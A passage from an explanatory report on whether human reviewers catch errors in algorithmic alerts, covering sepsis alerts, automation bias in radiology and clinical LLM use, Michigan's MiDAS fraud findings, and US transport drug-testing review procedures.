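The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a commercial version in April 2026. The supporting study measured accuracy in 7,732 hospital visits, and its results were worse than the earlier ones. According to Innolitics (2026), which publishes FDA data, the software flagged 79.4% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged 10.5% of other patients, about twice the rate in Henry and colleagues' data. The company had aimed for the lower end of the margin of error around the 79.4% figure to be above 80%, but it was 74.2%. At the 2.1% base rate in Henry and colleagues' study, these figures would give a PPV of about 14%.

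### How many minutes does each alert get?

The time available for each check is easy to calculate:

minutes per alert = staff minutes available / number of alerts

Two of the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, Michigan and MetroHealth in Cleveland, each saw about 270 patients a day. With both models set to catch 60% of cases, the one at Michigan would flag about 51 patients a day, or roughly 25 per 12-hour shift, and the one at MetroHealth would flag about 14, or roughly 7 per shift.

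Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and each hospital can spare two hours of nursing time per shift (both numbers are invented). MetroHealth needs only about 70 minutes. Michigan needs more than four hours, so its nurses must either spend less than five minutes on each patient or leave half of them unchecked.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it counts each patient once and assumes the work is spread evenly. At Michigan, staff would have to answer 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, which is nearly six hours of work at ten minutes each. Alerts also cluster soon after patients arrive, when nurses are already busy.

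A lower threshold catches more sepsis cases but leaves staff less time to check each alert. The next table applies Dutta and colleagues' results to 1,000 patients, 29 of whom have sepsis, with a total of 880 minutes for staff to check the alerts.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 212 | 88 |
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 24 | 18 |
| Minutes per flagged patient | 4 | 10 |

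The share of sepsis cases that the whole system catches is the detector's sensitivity multiplied by the share of correct alerts that nurses recognise. If nurses with ten minutes recognise 90% of correct alerts, the higher threshold catches about 16 cases. The lower threshold catches as many only if nurses with four minutes still recognise about two-thirds. None of the evaluations measured how recognition changes with the time available, so a hospital that chooses a threshold based only on the detector's sensitivity may make care worse.

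### Alarm fatigue

People pay less attention to alerts when most of them are false. This is known as alarm fatigue, and it is partly a reasonable response to experience. If 4% of alerts are correct and the errors are independent, there is a 44% chance that the next 20 alerts a nurse sees will all be false. If 25% are correct, the chance is about 0.3%.

Response rates to sepsis alerts vary widely. Henry and colleagues report that users of earlier systems typically responded to 6% to 45% of alerts. According to Mirugwe's *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Clinicians using TREWS evaluated 73% of alerts within three hours and 89% eventually. But they were less likely to respond promptly after many alerts in the previous 24 hours, and more likely to dismiss a correct alert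 in the evening or at night. Possible explanations include fatigue and lack of time.

A high response rate doesn't show that the reviews are good. Henry and colleagues' counts imply that clinicians dismissed 29% of the alerts about patients who had sepsis according to the records, and confirmed about 25% of the alerts about patients who did not. Some of the dismissals may have been correct at the time, because the patient developed sepsis later. Overall, the clinicians' review raised the PPV from 27% to 51%.

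Hospitals often try to reduce alert fatigue by muting further alerts about a patient for several hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that muting for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, although most of the remaining ones would still be false. Tuttle and colleagues found that patients who later developed sepsis often had an early false alarm, which muted the alerts closer to the onset, and that with muting the model did barely better than chance.

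### May a nurse say no?

Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, refused to follow a sepsis alert while helping out in his hospital's emergency department. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how the alert flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluids could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give them anyway. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

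Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, summarising a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes a sepsis alert about a patient of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. Beebe was sure the software had failed to take the patient's leukaemia into account, but the hospital's rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor agreed to override it. Her judgement counted because a doctor happened to be nearby. She also said she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and was wrong.

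These individual accounts don't show how common such rules are. Hart's hospital told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. That may well be its official policy, but a nurse may find it hard to rely on when a senior colleague has just given her or him a direct order.

Nurses who can overrule alerts still have to check them. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. That share would be far lower than for any of the sepsis models above. But staff must evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are in danger. Kaiser says it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

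In November 2025, members of the New York State Nurses Association rallied at City Hall and told council members that hospitals were spending money on AI while their units were short of staff. The two complaints are connected, because nurses on a short-staffed unit have less time for each alert.

### Why hospitals require a response

Hospitals have good reasons to require staff to answer sepsis alerts, because staff often ignore optional ones and a patient with sepsis can deteriorate within hours. In Henry and colleagues' data, after adjustment for other differences, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order a median of 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert promptly. HCA says its staff screen patients an average of 12 minutes after an alert.

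Clinical judgement is also weakest in some cases where an alert could help most. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient lacked the typical symptoms. A nurse may therefore be sure that the software is wrong when the patient has sepsis without those symptoms.

There is some evidence that alerts save lives overall. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis that pooled 18 studies of mortality, found that the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system. But studies that compare a hospital before and after it introduces alerts can exaggerate the benefit. Staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate among known cases even if no lives are saved.

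These arguments justify requiring somebody to examine the patient, but they are much weaker support for requiring treatment. An examination takes a few minutes, so it is worthwhile even if the chance of sepsis is low. A large dose of fluids, however, could have seriously harmed Hart's patient. A hospital could require a prompt examination and still let the nurse hold off on treatment while a doctor decides.

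### What blame does to the review

Suppose missing a case of sepsis does 50 times as much harm as treating a patient who doesn't have it. By the decision rule used earlier, staff should treat when the chance of sepsis is above 1/51, or about 2%. If a nurse examines a flagged patient and puts the chance at 0.5%, she should overrule the alert.

If a hospital disciplines nurses for wrong overrides but never for unnecessary treatment, complying with the alert is always safer for the nurse. She will start the protocol even when the chance of sepsis is 0.5%, and perhaps when it is 0.05%. Having to find a doctor before overriding also encourages her to comply, because it may take longer than drawing the blood. She still reviews each alert, but she has little reason to use her judgement, so the review is nominal.

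Complying does not fully protect a nurse either. US nurses hold their own licences, and a state board can discipline a nurse for carrying out an order she should have known was dangerous. The EU's Platform Work Directive forbids platforms from punishing reviewers who overrule software, but it was not written for hospitals.

Pressure to comply can also make the software look more accurate than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a culture and repeated doses of antibiotics count as evidence of suspected infection. If an alert leads staff to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the records may wrongly show a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, although sepsis rates at their four sites did not change noticeably after the new model was introduced.

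A hospital that investigates only the overrides that went badly will miss every case in which a nurse was wrong to follow an alert. It could instead review a random sample of the alerts nurses overrode and the alerts they followed, and judge each decision by what the nurse could have known at the bedside.

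## Does a human reviewer catch the machine's errors?

Hospitals and companies rarely learn whether a reviewer judged an alert correctly, because they don't know who really stole drugs or faked a trip. Researchers know the right answers in their experiments because they choose the cases and often plant the errors themselves. They have found that people looking for something rare tend to overlook it when it appears, and that people tend to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

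### Missing what is rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were about equally good at telling targets from other items whether targets were common or rare. But their decision criterion, the amount of evidence they required before reporting a target, shifted by 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. The true average may be smaller, because the biggest shifts came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons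 lacked usable data.

A simple model explains the shift. Suppose each image gives the observer an impression of some strength. Without a target the strength averages 0, with a target it averages d, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. The observer reports a target when the strength exceeds a threshold t. If p is the share of images with a target, the threshold that produces the fewest errors is

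t = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − p)/p]

The second term is zero when half the images have a target, and it grows as targets become rarer. The table uses d = 3, which reproduces the 7% miss rate in the top row.

| Images with a target | Best threshold | Targets missed | Other images wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 6.7% |
| 5% | 2.48 | 30% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 0.1% |

If 100 of 10,000 images contained a target, an observer who kept the threshold from the top row would miss 7 targets and wrongly report 661 other images. With the threshold from the bottom row, the observer would miss 51 targets and wrongly report only 12 images. Demanding more evidence is therefore sensible if the two errors are equally bad, but not if missing a target is much worse than a false alarm, as it is when the target is a bomb.

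Reviewers of theft alerts also look for something rare. Most of the experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and hospitals in Bluesight's data confirmed theft in about 5% of the investigations that software triggered. Even a reviewer who is rested and has enough time can drift towards dismissing alerts, which protects innocent nurses but leaves more thieves at work.

The drift depends on what reviewers learn about their past decisions. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Most investigators of staff get no such feedback. In some experiments where people classified items without feedback, the drift went the other way, and people stretched a category to include milder examples as it became rarer. In search tasks, removing feedback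 mostly just weakened the usual bias. Deciding whether a nurse's charting looks suspicious is arguably closer to classifying than to searching, so an investigator who seldom sees a real theft might start to treat ordinary sloppiness as suspicious, though nobody seems to have tested this on investigators.

Selective feedback can also make people too suspicious. In a mammography experiment that Caruso and colleagues describe, researchers gave observers summaries that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed, and the observers began to report too many. A hospital may have the same effect on its investigators if it tells them about every thief they missed but never about the innocent people they accused.

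### Following wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known radiology experiment on automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying what the images show. An AI system suggested a category for each mammogram.

The AI was fictitious, and the researchers had chosen its suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, as *Augmentation or erosion?* explains. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The last column below gives the approximate score over those 40, calculated from the published results.

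| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The AI scored 70%, with 28 of its 40 suggestions correct. The less experienced groups would have scored higher by copying every suggestion, because they followed most of the wrong ones and rejected some of the right ones. The very experienced group did about as well as the AI, but had only five members. The scoring was strict, since a radiologist who chose a neighbouring category presumably got no credit. The results don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

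Wrong suggestions that overstate the danger are the closest parallel to a false alarm about an employee, and inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern for brain scans on which an AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with its false marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The study had only nine readers, so the differences between the groups could be due in large part to the individuals in them.

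*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether training prevents the problem. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

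Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Because only three of the six cases contained errors, the doctors' scores on those three probably fell by about twice as much. The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so the course may have helped, but it did not stop the flawed advice from lowering scores.

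The control group also had AI advice, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals made that comparison. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct advice helped them a great deal, and incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check. Alerts about theft or cheating are among the hardest to check.

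These experiments may still exaggerate how readily people would follow a theft alert. Most of the AI's mammogram suggestions were right, whereas most theft alerts are wrong. Reviewers may learn to distrust theft alerts, but only if they find out which ones were false. If a hospital fires a flagged nurse after a poor investigation and records the case as confirmed theft, the reviewer gets another reason to trust the software.

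Better AI creates a different problem because its errors are rare. If a system is wrong once in 200 cases, the reviewer may miss its errors for the same reasons that screeners miss bombs.

### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination did better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

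In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) present a later meta-analysis, which AI agents update automatically as new experiments appear. As of October 2026, it included 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed a comparison with the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This analysis and the earlier one share almost no studies but reach similar conclusions.

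The averages combine experiments with very different results. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers themselves checked only 30 at each stage. The newer analysis excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which many fraud detectors resemble.

The negative average doesn't show that an employer would do better to remove the reviewer. In most of the experiments, people and AI worked on the same task, but a reviewer of alerts can do things the detector cannot, such as ask a driver why the trip took so long. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although they warn that this may reflect other features of those experiments.

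Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. Suppose a detector flags 100 employees for theft, 5 of them guilty, and a reviewer clears 80 of the 95 innocent ones but also 2 of the guilty. The review is clearly worthwhile if wrongly firing somebody does as much harm as letting a thief stay, but not if letting a thief stay does 50 times as much harm, at least when the only choice is between firing and doing nothing.

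### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The strongest evidence in favour of human review comes from a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women in Sweden. Half had AI-supported screening, and half had the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The other figures in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) or follow from its figures by subtraction.

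| | With AI support | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women with cancer | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found 76 more cancers, recalled only 7 more healthy women and did 44% fewer readings.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe software that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 but never recalled anyone itself. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, but they first read each examination without the software's marks on suspicious areas. They could refer doubtful cases to a meeting where two radiologists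 decided jointly.

The developers had calibrated the software to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of examinations, which would be about 5,300 women in the trial. The radiologists recalled only 1,110 women in total, so even if all the recalled women had a score of 10, the radiologists cleared nearly four in five of those the software rated most at risk. They did not simply approve its output, although they had instructions to recall anyone in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

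The sorting may also have eased the problem of rare targets. Only about 6 in 1,000 women in the AI group had a cancer that screening detected. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of such cancers had a score of 10. If that held in the trial, between 5% and 6% of the women in the high-risk group had such a cancer, so the radiologists knew which scans to examine most closely.

The radiologists were also experienced. Fourteen of the 16 had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and 12 read at least 5,000 examinations a year. Only those with more than two years' experience could read examinations alone.

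Most importantly, doctors had a reliable way to find out who had cancer. Recalled women had further tests, and a laboratory confirmed any cancer by examining a tissue sample, usually from a biopsy. Missed cancers also often came to light when women developed symptoms before their next screening. A hospital that suspects a nurse of stealing drugs has no comparably reliable test. A recall, though frightening, is also a much milder interim measure than a suspension, because its purpose is to get better evidence.

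The trial didn't vary these conditions one at a time, so it's unclear how much each contributed. It also had no group screened by AI alone, so it cannot show that AI and radiologists together do better than AI alone. The radiologists read all the examinations at one unit and knew which ones had AI support. Slightly fewer women in the AI group developed cancer between screenings (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

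### Michigan's unemployment-fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency provides a rough comparison between decisions with and without human review. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, a system that looked for mismatches between what unemployed people and their employers had reported. The agency recorded more than 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average (Michigan Public, 2015). The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest.

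Many mismatches had innocent explanations. According to Northern Express, a claimant called Martin had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. The agency wanted weekly figures, so she halved each payment. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and the software treated the difference as fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name.

After complaints, the agency reviewed 22,427 of the cases that the computer had decided alone and found no fraud in 20,965 (93%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of a broader review, finished in August 2017, of everyone who had received a fraud penalty between October 2013 and August 2015 and had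 not appealed.

| | Decided by computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 |

The 44% for findings with some human involvement should therefore be compared with 85%, not with the 93% from the earlier and smaller review.

Even this comparison is uncertain, because the agency did not choose at random which cases to send to an investigator, and investigators may have received the cases with stronger evidence. If the two groups were alike to begin with, and investigators upheld every real fraud, they would have had to clear about 86% of the innocent claimants to lower the share of wrong findings from 85% to 44%. That would be a fairly good result, but nearly half of the people they accused would still have been innocent.

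The reasons for the reversals show what the investigators missed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down 6,872 reversals in cases with staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages for a whole quarter over its weeks. Someone who worked for two months and then lost their job would appear to have been earning while they claimed benefits. In these cases the staff accepted the same faulty calculation as the software, so their agreement did not independently confirm the finding. In another 15%, the agency reversed the finding after it contacted the claimant and got new information, which it could have tried to do before accusing them.

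A reversal does not always mean that the claimant did nothing wrong. Most of the people whose findings the agency reversed in the broader review had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The agency may also have cleared some people who had committed fraud, because it reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers would not cooperate.

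By then the state had taken money from people's wages and tax refunds. WKAR (2017) reports that the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people and was refunding $20.8 million. In 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action by claimants.

### Can a review rule make things worse?

The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and staff must now review every accusation. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has questioned this kind of safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he observes that many policies let a government use an algorithm if a person oversees it, but legislators have seldom examined whether people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, the requirement reduces scrutiny of a flawed algorithm without fixing it.

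Michigan's figures support part of this argument. All 22,589 findings in the right-hand column of the table, including the roughly 9,900 that the agency later reversed, would have satisfied a rule requiring an investigator in every case. Complaints also continued after the reform. In 2021 a lawyer told Bridge Michigan that he got calls every day from people with similar problems. Similarly, in the Uber litigation, the driver who had been given an interview lost the right to an explanation of the software.

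A defender of such rules can reply that weak review is usually better than none. Findings that involved an investigator were wrong about half as often as those that did not, and clinicians who reviewed sepsis alerts from the TREWS system nearly doubled the share that were correct. The defender can add that governments and employers will use detectors anyway, so it would be foolish to give up a safeguard because it is imperfect.

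The reply is convincing if the organisation would use the detector with or without a reviewer, but not if the promise of review persuades a legislature or a hospital board to approve a detector it would otherwise reject. In that case, the people wrongly accused after a poor review would not have been accused without the rule. Before it punishes anyone, an organisation can check whether its reviewers catch errors by measuring how many known false alarms they clear.

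### Judging first and planting test cases

Reviewers who form their own opinion before they see the machine's result at least have something to compare it with. The Swedish radiologists did this in part. The separation was stricter in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, where two radiologists read each mammogram without the AI results and saw them only at the meeting about doubtful cases.

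People who make their own judgement before seeing the machine's can still defer to it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who rated mammograms and then saw an AI's assessment. Some changed their rating because the AI had detected something they had overlooked, but about as many changed it because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. Recording the first judgement still lets a supervisor see what changed and ask why.

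Hiding the software's conclusion from the reviewer is harder when the alerts are about staff. An investigator who receives only the files of flagged nurses knows that the software flagged each one. The hospital would have to mix in files of nurses the software had not flagged, much as investigators of suspicious deaths should send reviewers the records of every death.

Planted test cases can make people better at noticing rare targets. Airport screeners already get such tests, in the form of fictitious weapons projected into real bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a letter T among Ls, and mixed in extra trials that always contained a T. The students found more of the rare targets without reporting more false ones. In a version with two possible targets, the share found rose from 68% to 76%.

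However, when all the planted cases contained one kind of target, the students got better at finding that kind but not the other. A hospital that planted only cases of nurses stealing leftover fentanyl might therefore not help reviewers recognise a pharmacist who falsifies deliveries.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier study tested seven remedies and only concentrated bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, worked. Those bursts also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

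An employer who wants to protect innocent staff should also plant false alarms, such as old alerts that staffing records have since explained. Most employers have few such cases, and a reviewer who correctly clears all 20 in a small test could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%.

### Explanations and second readers

In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from an AI that explained its output. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Explanations may tend to make people follow the AI more, which would explain both findings. Following the AI more helps when it is usually right, but a detector of rare events is usually wrong about the people it flags, so a persuasive explanation could do harm.

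An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can check it. Reviewers will mostly just agree with "high risk because of unusual wasting patterns", but an investigator who reads "no record of 25 micrograms of fentanyl withdrawn at 14:10 on Tuesday" knows which chart to open. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests showing the system's confidence, teaching users how it reaches its results and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the mammogram experiment did not test these measures.

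Results are also mixed for the most familiar safeguard, a second reader. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced the number of targets missed because they were rare, and another in which it did not. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis suggesting that a second radiologist finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, but second readers can also increase false alarms.

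The effect on innocent people depends on what the second reader can do. In breast screening, either radiologist's concern can lead to a recall, so adding a reader tends to catch more cancers and worry more healthy women. Under a rule like Uber's, which required two employees to agree before it closed an account, a second reader can only reduce the number of people punished.

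## Workplace drug testing: a second test and a medical reviewer

A second reader who looks at the same X-ray or trip record can easily repeat the first reader's mistake. This is less of a problem in US drug testing of truck drivers, pilots, train crews and other transport workers, because each check uses different evidence. Employers also normally don't learn the result until a doctor has reviewed it.

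Congress required the testing in 1991, and the U.S. Department of Transportation sets out the procedure in a regulation, 49 CFR Part 40. The programme covers about 6.8 million tests a year, according to the department's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2025). Employers test workers before hiring them, at random, after accidents, and when a supervisor has good reason to suspect drug use.

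### One specimen in two bottles

The worker provides at least 45 millilitres of urine. A collector pours 30 into one bottle and 15 into another, and seals both while the worker watches. The laboratory stores the second bottle, called the split specimen, unopened in case the worker disputes the result.

The laboratory screens urine from the first bottle with an immunoassay, an inexpensive test in which antibodies bind to molecules of a particular shape. The antibodies also bind to some legal medicines that are close enough in shape to a banned drug, so the laboratory must confirm a positive screen by mass spectrometry before reporting it. Mass spectrometry breaks compounds into charged fragments and identifies the compounds by the fragments' masses. A medicine that binds to the antibodies seldom produces the same fragments as the drug.

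Both tests have cutoffs. The table gives the current ones for some of the drugs in the urine panel, in nanograms per millilitre.

| Drug | Screen | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Marijuana | 50 | 15 |
| Cocaine | 150 | 100 |
| Amphetamine | 500 | 250 |
| Hydrocodone | 300 | 100 |
| Oxycodone | 100 | 100 |
| Codeine or morphine | 2,000 | 2,000 |

The confirmation cutoff for marijuana is lower because the antibodies respond to several related compounds at once, while mass spectrometry measures only one.

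If the level is below either cutoff, the laboratory reports a negative, so neither the worker nor the employer finds out when the screen was a false alarm.

### A doctor who hears the worker first

The laboratory sends a confirmed positive to a medical review officer, a doctor who checks the paperwork and then interviews the worker, usually by telephone. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.137* requires the officer to verify the result as positive unless the worker has a legitimate medical explanation. That explanation is usually a valid prescription. The officer may not question whether the worker's own doctor should have prescribed the drug.

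The officer can look for new evidence as well as listen to the employee. Staff can call the pharmacy to confirm that a prescription is genuine. The officer can also order further laboratory tests, according to a copy of the rules published by the compliance firm J. J. Keller. One test distinguishes two mirror-image forms of methamphetamine, because a legal nasal inhaler contains one and street methamphetamine mostly contains the other.

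Under Part 40, an officer who can't reach the worker asks the employer to pass on a message to call, without telling the employer why. The officer may verify the positive without an interview if the worker doesn't call within 72 hours of getting the message, or if nobody can reach the worker within ten days. A worker who needs to find medical records can get up to five extra days. A worker who missed the interview because of a serious illness can ask the officer to reopen the case within 60 days.

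An employer who has to pass on such a message may well guess the reason. But if the officer accepts the worker's explanation, the employer receives an ordinary negative result.

After a verified positive, the worker has 72 hours to ask for a test of the split specimen. A different certified laboratory must do the test, and the employer has to make sure it happens even if the worker can't pay up front. The second laboratory looks only for the drug that the first one found and does not apply the usual cutoff, since a drug can break down in storage. If it doesn't find the drug, the officer cancels the result.

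### Why a different kind of test is worth so much

In the earlier odds formula, an alert multiplied the odds of guilt by s/(1 − c). That factor is the test's likelihood ratio (LR), and a second test multiplies the odds again by its own:

odds after both tests = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂

Suppose 100 of 10,000 workers have a particular drug in their urine, and the immunoassay detects 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others. (All these numbers are invented.) Its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. A positive result therefore raises the odds that a worker has the drug in their urine from 1:99 to 19:99, which is a PPV of 16%.

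If mass spectrometry confirms 98% of the correct alerts and 0.1% of the false alarms, a confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 980. That would raise the odds that an alert is correct to about 188 to 1 and the PPV to 99.5%.

This calculation is correct only if LR₂ describes people who have already failed the first test. If the two tests tend to make the same mistakes, LR₂ is much smaller. Suppose the laboratory saves money by repeating the immunoassay instead of using mass spectrometry. If the repeat's errors were independent, its likelihood ratio would again be 19. But if a legal medicine caused 80% of the false alarms, the workers taking it would all fail again, along with 5% of the other drug-free workers tested. The repeat would flag 81% of the drug-free workers and 95% of those with the drug, so its likelihood ratio would be only 1.17.

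| Tests failed | Workers with the drug | Drug-free workers | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunoassay only | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Immunoassay, then mass spectrometry | 93 | 0.5 | 99.5% |
| Two immunoassays, independent errors | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| Two immunoassays, shared cause of error | 90 | 401 | 18% |

The worker in the bottom row has failed two tests but is still probably drug-free. When an investigator rereads the records behind a theft alert, or an editor rereads a flagged manuscript, the review is often much like the second immunoassay.

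Even mass spectrometry shares some causes of error with the screen. If a collector puts a drug-free worker's name on both bottles of a drug user's urine, every laboratory will correctly find the drug, but the result will be reported for the wrong person. If this happened to one drug-free worker in 10,000, the number of drug-free workers who fail both tests would nearly triple, from 0.5 to about 1.4. Testing the split specimen wouldn't help them, because both bottles contain the same urine.

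### How many alerts survive each check

Public data on how often laboratories fail to confirm a positive screen are poor. *Ensure Accurate Drug Tests with a Medical Review Officer*, a page from Concentra, which sells testing services, cites a study in which false positives occurred in as many as 5% to 10% of cases, but it doesn't define "case". If 5% of all drug-free specimens failed the screen and laboratories confirmed a drug in 1.4% of all specimens, nearly four in five positive screens would be false alarms. If the figure is instead the share of positive screens that are wrong, at most one in ten would be false alarms.

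The evidence about the medical review is much better, although it is old. SAMHSA, the federal agency for substance abuse and mental health, worked with two research organisations to analyse records from one large review firm. The records covered more than 7 million urine specimens collected between 2003 and 2009.

In federally regulated tests from 2006 and 2007, laboratories confirmed a drug in about 1.4% of specimens, and review officers overturned roughly 9% to 15% of those positives. Officers upheld every positive for PCP, which has no medical use, and more than 99% of those for marijuana and cocaine, but they overturned 70% of the opiate positives in 2006 and 82% in 2007.

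For amphetamines in regulated tests, the share of laboratory-confirmed positives that medical reviewers overturned rose from about 25% in 2003 to 82% in 2009. The researchers suspected the rise occurred because more adults were taking prescribed stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The laboratories probably identified the drug correctly nearly every time, but by 2009 a positive result was weak evidence that the worker had broken the rules.

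These differences suggest that the officers really were reviewing the results, because the positives they overturned are concentrated among drugs available by prescription. They don't show that every cleared worker was innocent. Someone can get a prescription by exaggerating symptoms or take far more than the prescribed dose, and a urine test usually can't reveal either.

The same study found high overturn rates for oxycodone (74% by 2009) and hydrocodone (88%) in private employers' unregulated tests. The Department of Transportation added both drugs to its panel in a 2017 rule, so medical review is probably at least as important for transport workers now as it was in 2009. The older figures can't show the current overturn rate, however.

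### Waiting to remove a worker

Part 40 forbids employers from standing a worker down, which means, for example, taking a driver off the road after the laboratory confirms a drug but before the medical review officer has finished. An employer that wants to do this needs a waiver from a federal transport agency.

Before an employer can stand workers down, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Rule 49 CFR Part 40 Section 40.21* requires it to explain why doing so is necessary for safety. The employer must also report how many laboratory positives its workers had over the previous two years and what percentage the medical review officer upheld, which is in effect the PPV of its own alerts.

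The employer must also have a written policy with the following protections:

- The worker keeps full pay and benefits.
- The worker stops only safety-sensitive duties, and everyone in the same job category gets the same treatment.
- The medical review begins no later than the removal, and the removal lasts at most five days unless the officer says in writing that the review needs longer.
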